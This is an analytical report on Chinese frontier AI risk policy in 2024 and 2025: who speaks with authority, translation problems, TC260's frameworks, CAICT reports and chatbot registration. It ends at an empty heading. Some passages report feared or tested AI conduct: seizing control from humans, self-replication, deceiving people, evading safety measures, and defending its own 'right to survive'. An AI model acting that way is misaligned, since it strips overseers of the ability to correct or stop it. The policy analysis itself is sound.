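# Chinese proposals on frontier AI risk and international cooperation in 2024

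## Who speaks for China on AI policy, and with what authority

During 2024, Chinese speakers ranging from the premier to university professors publicly described what they feared from the most capable AI systems and how they wanted countries to cooperate on them. Some spoke for the state, some for an institute or a company, and many only for themselves. Foreign readers tend to mistakenly treat all these statements as "China's position", which hides the bargaining among many bodies that goes into Chinese policy, as Chatham House argued in *Who decides China’s foreign policy?* (2021).

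### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, so a frontier system of 2024 may be an ordinary one two years later. This definition closely follows *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments signed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the UK government published. The declaration also counts as frontier AI narrower systems whose abilities could cause comparable harm, such as a model for bioengineering.

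Frontier risk is severe harm from frontier AI systems, and the 2024 debate was mostly about two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when someone uses a system, for example, to make a biological weapon or run a cyberattack. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) include very different events under loss of control. A system might quickly copy itself beyond its developer's reach, or people might cede power to AI so gradually that no single moment stands out.

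Chinese statements on AI are also hard to translate because the word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of runaway systems, hackers, or chatbots that give politically unwelcome answers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in the subject, uses "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear.

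### The position at the start of 2024

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's official statement of principles for AI worldwide. In November China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. Later that month Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

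The Declaration asks little of those who signed it. They resolved to:

- identify the safety risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them
- develop their own risk-based policies, which may differ with national circumstances and law
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The Declaration set no limits on what anyone may build and created no body to monitor compliance. It assigned companies at the frontier a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not require them to test. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also notes that it placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gives a reason for signing that does not depend on fear of AI. Chinese officials worry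 about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing kept them included. The signature does show that the Chinese government was willing to endorse a text about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier systems.

International talks on AI fall into three tracks. Track 1 talks, such as those between the Chinese and American governments, are between officials. Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, while Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, whose joint statements bind no government. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier safety. Most participants came from foreign policy and the military rather than science. Track 2 statements can still have well-connected signatories. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs,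 signed one in Beijing in March 2024.

### The ladder of authority

*Understanding China's Political System* (Lawrence and Martin, 2012), a guide for the US Congress, gives rules of thumb for ranking Chinese political texts by authority. Texts that the leaders approved together rank above anything one leader says, and those of the Communist Party's Central Committee rank highest. The published version of a speech ranks above the words as spoken. The guide dates from just before Xi Jinping took over, when a committee of nine led the Party by consensus. Since then, Xi has drawn decisions in every policy area towards the centre and enlarged his own authority, according to *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. A statement from Xi therefore probably carries more authority now than the 2012 ranking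 suggests.

**Party leadership.** The highest-ranking Chinese text on AI safety from 2024 is a single clause from the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a July meeting that set economic and social policy for years ahead. The clause calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leaders think (Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, is a short guide to the layers of policy). Sheehan told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, that no earlier document at this level had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety. Such a clause obliges the bureaucracy to act, but the Central Committee did not specify how. Half a year later, in *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI was sure the clause would be implemented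 but still could not say which steps that would involve.

**State Council and premier.** The State Council, China's cabinet, carries out the Party centre's decisions and runs the country day to day, according to He's (2022) *Statement for the Record*, testimony to the same US commission. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China’s Adaptive Policy Communication*, a study of nearly 5,000 State Council and Party directives, explains that such directives carry the authority of the whole leadership. A premier's remarks at a conference show which phrases the leadership is comfortable with, but they are not instructions. Even formal plans can be delayed. In May 2024 the State Council listed a national AI law as "under preparation", but in July an official of the legislature signalled a preference for flexible use of existing rules.

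**Ministries and the cyberspace regulator.** China's firmest commitments on AI come from this level. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led the writing of binding rules, and developers had registered 302 generative AI services under its 2023 measures by the end of 2024. Binding rules are not always enforced, and companies widely ignored the regulator's 2022 rule on watermarks for AI-generated video. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research ethics and sent its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes industrial standards. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, and in March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said human control of AI was one of the country's aims.

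Lawrence and Martin write that Chinese government bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. The Foreign Ministry can therefore make proposals to other governments and commit China's diplomacy, but it needs a higher authority to make the industry ministry or the cyberspace regulator change anything at home.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China and works under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. In September 2024 it published a list of AI risks and remedies, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) calls it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", and not law. The framework has no legal force, but that description understates what tends to follow such documents. Within four months TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed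 to put the framework into effect, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect during 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, take this record as a sign that TC260 writes mainly for Chinese ministries and developers. If so, its texts are better evidence of real intentions than a paper written for foreign readers would be.

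The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry, and some of its former leaders have moved to government posts. Official guidance defines the purpose of think tanks as "serving Party and government policymaking" (translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project). In a December 2023 white paper, CAICT's researchers discussed loss of control and the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, drawing largely on foreign sources. Such a paper doesn't commit the ministry to anything, but it does show which ideas officials are likely to read about.

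**Universities and state-backed laboratories.** Professors matter more in AI policy in China than in the United States, because they fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. According to Sheehan, company executives often dominate the American debate. But Chinese professors disagree with one another, and an exchange at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 cannot be taken as a national position. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

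A company's pledge binds at most that company. Zhipu AI, a developer of large models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese firms agreed to a domestic set of commitments in December. But companies can make themselves heard by the government. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that Tencent coined the bland term "deep synthesis" for deepfakes, and that the regulator then used it in the title of a regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that after the AI company DeepSeek surprised the world in January 2025, its chief executive was soon invited to meet the premier and Xi.

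Independent groups such as Concordia AI come last. They advise, convene and translate, and nothing they say commits any part of the state.

This hierarchy of authority simplifies the politics. Several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI policy in 2024, and where top leaders had addressed a question in only a clause, those below them had considerable room to interpret it.

### Human control, from a professor's paper to the premier's speech

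The idea that people must keep control of AI turns up on nearly every rung, which makes it a useful test.

In 2021 Gao Wen and several co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They described how a system could improve itself repeatedly until it was far beyond human understanding. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". This was a scientific opinion, but Gao had unusual access and had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018.

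In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued a set of ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms came from one ministry and were not legally binding, but Xi's initiative of October 2023 contained almost the same words, which made them a principle with the leadership's backing. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that humans must control machines and not the reverse (Caixin Global, *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development*, 2024). He also called for "a red line that must not be crossed" (AFP, *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development*). *AI Safety in China #9*, a Concordia AI newsletter, reports that Li was answering a question about China's role and finds no new policy in his remarks.

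TC260's version followed in September 2024 and is much more specific than the premier's. The last risk it lists is that AI might acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". As a technical remedy, the committee recommends only that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, have efficient emergency controls. These would help with a malfunctioning system in a power grid, but much less with one that had already copied itself elsewhere. In separate guidelines, TC260 told users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control.

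The most senior speakers made the vaguest statements. The text most likely to change what Chinese developers do came from a standards committee, TC260, which in January 2025 included loss of control in its draft list of subjects for future standards.

The dates and Sheehan's account of academics' influence are consistent with a single idea having passed from a professor to the president, but nobody has documented the path. Sheehan reads an older official slogan, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", as mainly about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Some of that meaning may survive in the newer phrase.

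### Concordia AI and the other interpreters

Most people who follow this debate in English depend on a few analysts and translators, including Sheehan and colleagues at Carnegie, the China Media Project, and DigiChina. Concordia AI publishes more on frontier risk than anyone else, through long annual surveys, a newsletter, and databases of policy documents and research papers.

The group discloses that it takes no money from governments or political groups, but that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore and holds an expert post on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. It also has an interest in finding that China cares about AI risk, because promoting international cooperation on AI safety is one of its stated aims, and Ng, in an interview for the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), presented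 its work as a counter to influential voices who claimed that China does not care.

Summaries and translations can shift the emphasis of Chinese statements on AI risk. AFP quoted Li at Davos as wanting a red line so that AI develops in a direction "conducive to the progress of humanity". The World Economic Forum's own selection of the premier's remarks, in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), quotes him on risks to "security and ethics". Four months later, Concordia AI's survey described the same remarks as a discussion of red lines that AI must not cross "in order to avoid existential risks", though the words quoted by the other two outlets don't mention existential risks. Similarly, TC260's official English version has "there is a risk" that AI will seek control, while the China Media Project translated the Chinese as "it is not ruled out".

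However, Concordia AI regularly publishes findings contrary to its hopes, which a group writing propaganda would leave out. In the same survey, it reported that top leaders were promoting AI development and safety together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and that the government's main annual report for 2024 did not mention general AI or large models.

The more serious problem is that these sources are selective. Concordia AI limited the section on experts in its review of 2024 to those who had voiced concern about frontier risk, and acknowledged that others hold different views. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a collection of quotations published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, and its title shows that it is selective too. It includes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security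 Council that AI might cause human extinction. Such collections are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists hold these views and can state them in public without apparent penalty, but they cannot show how common the views are among Chinese scientists, let alone among officials. Surveys of the wider public do not help, since Concordia AI could not find one with a fully representative sample.

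## What Chinese documents mean by frontier AI risk

### The meanings of *anquan*

Any count of Chinese statements on frontier risk depends first on how the counter translates *anquan* (安全). English distinguishes safety, which means that a system does no harm, from security, which means that nobody can break into it or steal it. In debates about AI, "safety" has also come to suggest dangerous capabilities and loss of control. *Anquan* covers all of this, but a writer can narrow it with a second noun, as in *shuju anquan* (data security) or *neirong anquan* (content security, which means keeping out illegal or politically unwelcome material). With only "AI" in front of it, *anquan* could mean any of these things, and a reader has to work out which from the text that follows.

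Some translators treat "safety" and "security" as interchangeable. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short regulatory notice, calls the same document an "AI safety governance framework" in its headline and the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in its first sentence. In other places the choice changes the meaning. The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) opens with a commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security", which sounds like the Party's general formula for balancing economic growth against threats to the state. If the last word were "safety", the line would sound like a promise to weigh AI's growth against the harm AI might do.

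Chinese documents use *anquan* for three concerns that most foreign readers would treat as separate: controlling content and maintaining social stability, protecting systems and data, and preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

The most detailed rules are about content. In February 2024 TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote several of them in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. Providers must guard against content that incites "the subversion of state power" and suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. In its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI judged the requirements to be mainly about social stability and content moderation.

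Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), published that September with the English title "Foundation Model Safety Research Report", is a good example of a document about protecting systems and data. "Security" would have been a more helpful word than "Safety" in the title. The report describes 16 major risks, such as poisoned training data, flawed software tools, leaky plug-ins, invented facts and illegal output. It does not cover the weapons and runaway systems that a reader of the Bletchley Declaration would expect, and it comes closest to frontier risk in a line on users with malicious aims.

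Catastrophic risk appears in TC260's requirements of February 2024, in a passage on "potential long-term risks". TC260 told providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it did not require a test for these abilities. *AI Safety in China* left open whether later standards would add biological misuse and loss of control to the required testing.

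"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. Chinese writers have no established definition of it for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The centre finds two senses in general usage. A thing may stop working according to its rules or its operators' wishes, or people may lose the ability to steer and manage it. A self-driving car with a failed sensor fits the first sense, and a system that nobody can shut down fits the second. TC260 uses the first, milder sense when it lists "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" among the dangers to finance, energy and traffic. A keyword search would wrongly count that line as evidence of concern about runaway AI.

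### TC260's framework of September 2024

The framework is the fullest official Chinese list of AI risks from 2024. TC260 sorts 26 risks into two classes of 13. Inherent risks come from the technology's models, data and supporting systems. Application risks come from its use, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The list includes bias, data leaks, unreliable output and foreign export restrictions on chips. Three of the 26, all application risks, are frontier risks in the sense used here.

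TC260 lists weapons among the real-world risks, saying that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Zhang Ruiqing, of a think tank under the State Council, had described two biological risks in a January 2024 article that *AI Safety in China* summarised. Language models make dangerous knowledge easier to get, so more people could attempt an attack. Specialised biological design tools could also make the worst possible attack more severe, because they may generate dangerous substances that don't require any ingredient already under control. TC260's wording covers only the first of these risks.

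TC260 discusses cyberattacks in two places. Its entry on cyberspace risks lists AI that finds vulnerabilities, cracks passwords, writes malicious code and sends phishing emails. Its entry on weapons includes cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets.

TC260 classes the second, graver kind of loss of control, in which AI seizes control from humans, as an ethical risk. It puts this risk last, next to AI's challenge to "traditional social order". The classification is odd, since an AI system that acquired resources and copied itself would plainly be a real-world problem.

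A table at the end of the framework matches each risk to technical measures. For the three frontier risks the matches are thin:

| Risk | Technical measures attached | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs | A user who simply asks an intact model for attack code |
| AI used for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles | Keep services within a preset scope, cut features open to abuse, trace end use | Models that anyone can download and run privately |
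| AI becoming uncontrollable | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors | Systems outside those sectors, or copies elsewhere |

TC260 partly created the gap in the weapons row by also recommending that AI technologies be made public under open-source terms. A developer can't trace the end use of a model that strangers run on their own machines. Under data risks, TC260 also asks developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. That measure would do more here, because the model would never learn the material.

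The broader governance measures are more promising. TC260 calls for registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold and protecting their safety from design to maintenance, which resembles Western proposals to single out the most capable models for special oversight. But TC260 gives no number for the threshold, and the measure applies to application risks in general.

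### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version of the framework on 15 September 2025. According to Jiang (2025), in the article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* in the state newspaper China Daily, they said in the preface that they updated it because AI had progressed "beyond expectation", with advances such as reasoning models and cheap, capable open-source models.

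SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European office that monitors Chinese standards, describes three structural changes in the framework. A new class of "derivative" risks covers AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. A new five-level scale rates risk from low to "extremely serious" according to where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. The safety guidelines are now organized by stages of a system's life, from development to use, whereas the first version had separate lists for developers, providers and users.

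Version 2.0 better explains how the weapons risk arises. Training data often contains basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some AI systems can also look up outside documents while they answer. The heading for this risk is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. Here "loss of control" means know-how leaking to terrorists, a third sense of the term. The main remedy is to exclude weapons data from training. Sheehan and Singer cite this as a countermeasure in version 2.0, but TC260 had recommended it in almost the same words a year earlier.

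Sheehan and Singer also say version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights, the files that let anyone run or alter a model. Criminals could use them to train "malicious models". The drafters propose only that assessment of how flaws spread from such models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

Loss of control gained the most prominence of any risk. Preventing it is now one of the framework's governing principles and heads a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which says that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The 2024 version attributed the danger to the "fast development" of AI, while the new version, in Jiang's translation, attributes it to sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. This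 is closer to what Western researchers call an intelligence explosion. It also makes the emergency controls look weaker, because they help least when a system's abilities have suddenly exceeded what its operators planned for.

In an explainer quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the update had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". That seems right, though they are only considerations, since neither version is binding.

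### Leaders, institutes, state media and companies

The published quotations from Premier Li Qiang at Davos do not define the red line on human control in technical terms, so a developer could not use them to decide when to stop. Foreign Minister Wang Yi was more specific on 7 March, when he answered a question at a press briefing reported in *AI Safety in China*. Wang called for ensuring that AI is a force for good, that it is safe, and that it is fair. Under safety he included human control, AI that people can interpret and predict, and risk assessment, and he added that "brakes should be checked before setting off". Wang also sits in the Politburo, so his words carry more weight than an ordinary foreign minister's. Concordia AI saw the inclusion of safety among the three principles as a strong signal of government attention. However, every item Wang listed under safety would apply equally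 to a medical chatbot, and Concordia AI's account does not mention weapons. In the same briefing Wang attacked American technology restrictions as mistakes "with historic consequences", which suggests that diplomacy shaped his answer at least as much as worry about AI.

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, went into more detail. Concordia AI says that CAICT's September report with Alibaba Cloud and three more reports in December address frontier concerns, including loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. This overstates the coverage in the September report, which lists neither among its major risks.

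It fits the December report on risk governance better, though only just. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) sorts the harms AI can cause by who suffers them: individuals and organisations, the state and society, or all of humanity. The two harms in the last group are energy use and the misuse of nuclear and biochemical weapons capabilities. The report's evidence on weapons is OpenAI's statement that its o1 model had significantly raised the risk of misuse. When CAICT uses *shikong* (loss of control) in its own voice, it means malfunction, which it classes as an operational risk. The graver sense comes from foreign documents, chiefly the Bletchley Declaration and the categories of the British AI Safety Institute. The rest of the report is mostly management advice for companies. CAICT's researchers therefore knew the foreign debate well and passed it on to Chinese industry, but in 2024 they had added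 little to it.

State media took up the subject too. In July, Xinhua, the state news agency, published an article on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI, the article discussed agents that deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. In November, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published an essay on agents that focused more on manipulation of users' emotions and on unpredictable interactions between agents, which could, for example, cause stock market crashes. Neither article sets policy, but they show that editors at China's most closely supervised outlets, which officials read, regard loss of control as a respectable topic.

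According to Concordia AI, the heads of four Chinese start-ups that build large models spoke about risk at a Beijing conference in June. Baichuan's chief executive compared human-level general AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot AI's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the safety commitments the company had signed in Seoul, while ModelBest's was more worried about models in robots and consumer devices. All four had good reason to sound responsible before an audience of scientists, but the nuclear comparison may well have been sincere, because likening one's own product to a nuclear bomb is unlikely to reassure a regulator.

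### Wasil and Durgin's comparison

Wasil and Durgin made the best-known comparison of 2024 between Chinese and American statements on extreme AI risk. They searched for Chinese statements using the usual term for general AI in simplified characters, then related terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human intentions). They favoured statements by officials and professors at leading institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated where no English version existed. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

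A comparison of Chinese and American texts found that experts in both countries describe the same dangers: an intelligence explosion, systems that copy or modify themselves, and systems that escape human control. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University, for example, wrote in 2020 of AI that would harm humans to defend its own "right to survive". The biggest difference was that the Chinese texts dealt at length with content that might undermine the socialist system, while the American ones did not.

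The overlap is real, but Wasil and Durgin's method was almost certain to find one. They included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and they say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are. A Chinese professor who thinks loss of control is science fiction could not appear in the study. Neither the study nor MIRI's collection of quotations can therefore show how common these views are. On existential risk, Wasil and Durgin themselves refer to an "influential minority" of scholars.

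The speakers in the two samples also differ in rank. Three of the five American quotations on safety come from members of Congress. Of the seven Chinese ones, four come from academics and three from TC260's requirements of February 2024. Two of those three are about illegal content, so only one quotation from a state text concerns frontier risk, and that text is from a standards committee. This is partly because Chinese leaders, unlike American legislators, mostly don't argue in public. But the study is still comparing American politicians with Chinese academics, so any similarity it finds is weak evidence about the two governments.

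### Does China take frontier risk seriously?

Chinese documents have fewer passages on frontier risk than on content, but the number of passages is a poor measure of how much China cares about either. In the first TC260 framework, three of the 26 risks are frontier risks and about five concern what people read, hear and believe. Most of the rest concern faulty products, leaked data and insecure systems. Judging by the count alone would lead to the absurd conclusion that China doesn't care much about content either.

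The two subjects differ in enforcement. A company must pass tests that focus on content before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China, but TC260's frontier entries led to no comparable test in 2024. Sheehan and Singer reach a similar view for 2025. They say control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. The objection is therefore stronger when it is based on what companies must do than on what documents contain.

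It was reasonable to put content control ahead of frontier risks. Chatbots were already producing unwelcome content in 2024, while AI-made weapons and runaway systems were still forecasts, and regulators everywhere deal with present problems first. The United States also relied heavily on voluntary commitments by its companies that year. These points explain the order of priorities, but they do not show that regulators would address frontier risks later.

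By the end of 2024, Chinese state bodies had included weapons misuse and loss of control in official technical documents, in terms that Western specialists would recognise. These documents provide no evidence that the Chinese government was putting nearly as much effort into acting on these risks as it put into content.

### Frontier-risk frameworks since 2024

The most concrete Chinese framework so far is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for severe risks. A developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict release after a model crosses the yellow line, which is an early warning, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses the red line, which marks an intolerable risk. The laboratory tested recent models against these lines in areas including cyberattacks, biology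 and chemistry, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. Unlike TC260's framework, this one ties measurable signs of danger to specific responses, but companies do not have to follow it.

At higher levels of government, progress was narrower. In November 2025, the State Council's information office called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in a white paper on arms control. This appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger, according to *AI Safety in China*. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention AI-driven risks. The same month, an expert committee of the World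 Internet Conference, which the cyberspace regulator organises, published a report on the dangers AI poses to "even human survival", but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

In a 58-page report of November 2025, which *AI Safety in China* summarised, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated loss of control over general AI "medium-low priority" because the risk, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. This formula defers work on a risk until the technology has matured, when there may be little time left to prepare. CAICT partly recognised this problem and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that foreign safety tests tend to stress frontier risks, while Chinese ones look more at compliance with domestic laws and values. Because CAICT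 runs such tests itself, its observation is better evidence for the objection about content than anything a foreign critic has produced.

CAICT ran its own experiments on cyberattacks, where it judged the danger closer. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.AI), and rated nine medium risk and two high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. By January 2026, CAICT was contrasting AI *anquan* with traditional network and data security in the preface to its report on governing AI *anquan*, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It wrote that the carriers of risk are more varied, testing is harder, defences are still experimental, and the old management methods fit poorly.

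## Development and safety in China's domestic rules

China's domestic AI rules reflect its leaders' aim of advancing AI development and AI *anquan* together. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an unofficial draft written by legal scholars. Near the top, it gives the state a duty to "coordinate development and security", wording so brief that it could justify almost any policy.

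### Why development and safety should go together

Officials usually assert the principle without arguing for it, but their speeches and plans, together with scholars' draft laws, contain enough of the reasoning to reconstruct an argument:

1. China needs AI for its economy. Under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the government wants AI in 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).
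2. Unsafe AI would set that development back. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car, Concordia AI reports. Nobody can safely drive fast in a car that can't stop.
3. Falling behind is itself a danger. A country that relies on foreign chips and models can lose them when another government changes its mind.
4. The state can pursue both goals by fitting its rules to the risk. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a second scholars' draft, would make precautions depend on how large and likely a risk is, how advanced the technology is, and what the precautions cost.

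It follows that neither development nor safety should wait for the other.

The claim about falling behind matters most, because it makes development a kind of *anquan*. It is usually implicit, but it appears in practical provisions. In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standards committee TC260 tells providers to assess their supply of chips and software, with a focus on "supply continuity and stability". A company that might lose access to American chips therefore has an *anquan* problem under the same document that deals with harmful chatbot answers. The claim is plausible, and it holds for frontier risk too, since a country without strong models of its own would struggle to study dangerous ones or defend itself against them. But the United States can make the same argument, and if both governments act on it, each will feel less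 safe as the other speeds up. Ding seemed to see this problem when he called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable event with a high impact.

Critics can object that the principle allows development to take priority in every conflict. If falling behind is a security loss, any delay for safety also harms security, and an official can appeal to *anquan* on either side. The principle provides no way to weigh one against the other. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the five-year plan writes that, in practice, the state tends to tolerate uncertainty early on and often holds back sweeping rules until problems become "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". This permissiveness helped China's internet economy grow, but it is much less suited to frontier risk, where the first highly visible problem could itself be the catastrophe.

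Development does not take priority in every conflict, because the state puts safety first when the harm is immediate and politically sensitive. For example, a developer cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until regulators are satisfied with its political content, and the state accepts the delay this causes. The objection is right about severe harms that nobody has seen yet, because the principle alone gives officials no reason to act on them early.

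### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

The Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a 50-page resolution with 300 reform measures, which the Party wants to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes this call alongside another clause from the resolution, in which the Party says it will "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". That clause probably has more to do with content than with safety, because it directly follows reform of internet management in BNN Bloomberg's (2024) summary.

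Translations of *anquan* again differed. BNN Bloomberg wrote of an "AI security supervision system", while the official English version used "safety". Earlier official translations had not always done so.

The clause's placement is more informative than its wording. The Central Committee treated AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. Governments prepare for epidemics and earthquakes in advance because waiting for visible harm does too much damage. Handling AI the same way would depart significantly from the wait-and-see approach. However, the list also includes cybersecurity, which in China covers control of online information, so the placement does not show which harms the leaders had in mind.

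The Party also published a study guide to help officials interpret the resolution. According to Ng, Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, co-edited it. The guide adds an order of priority and advice on timing, both of which the clause lacks. It says that safety must not be sacrificed for development, and that officials should emphasise "forward-looking prevention" and keep risks as low as possible. It also refers approvingly to the EU's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards. The guide is the most authoritative answer to the objection that development always takes priority over safety. However, it is not a rule, and Concordia AI and Ng mention no responsible agency, threshold or penalty in their accounts of it.

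### How a chatbot gets registered

China's existing AI oversight in 2024 was the cyberspace regulator's registration regime. Under the regulator's 2023 measures, a start-up that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China needs a security assessment. SESEC explains that TC260's document of February 2024 set a clear standard for the assessment. If the start-up builds on another company's foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), that model must already be on file with the regulator.

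The start-up must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Its staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of these must be free of the 31 risks on TC260's list.

Next, the start-up writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, which it updates every month. Staff put at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The start-up then repeats the test with keyword searches and with text-classification software.

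Two more question banks test when the chatbot refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses every political question.

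The start-up may do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. Regulators then get access to the model before release to check its performance themselves. The provincial cyberspace office and the national regulator must both approve the chatbot before it can be registered. Concordia AI says the process resembles a licensing regime, which seems fair, since a developer who fails it cannot legally launch.

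Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator announced action against three companies that had put generative AI services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025) calls this the first publicly disclosed case of formal penalties under the measures.

### Which frontier risks the tests miss

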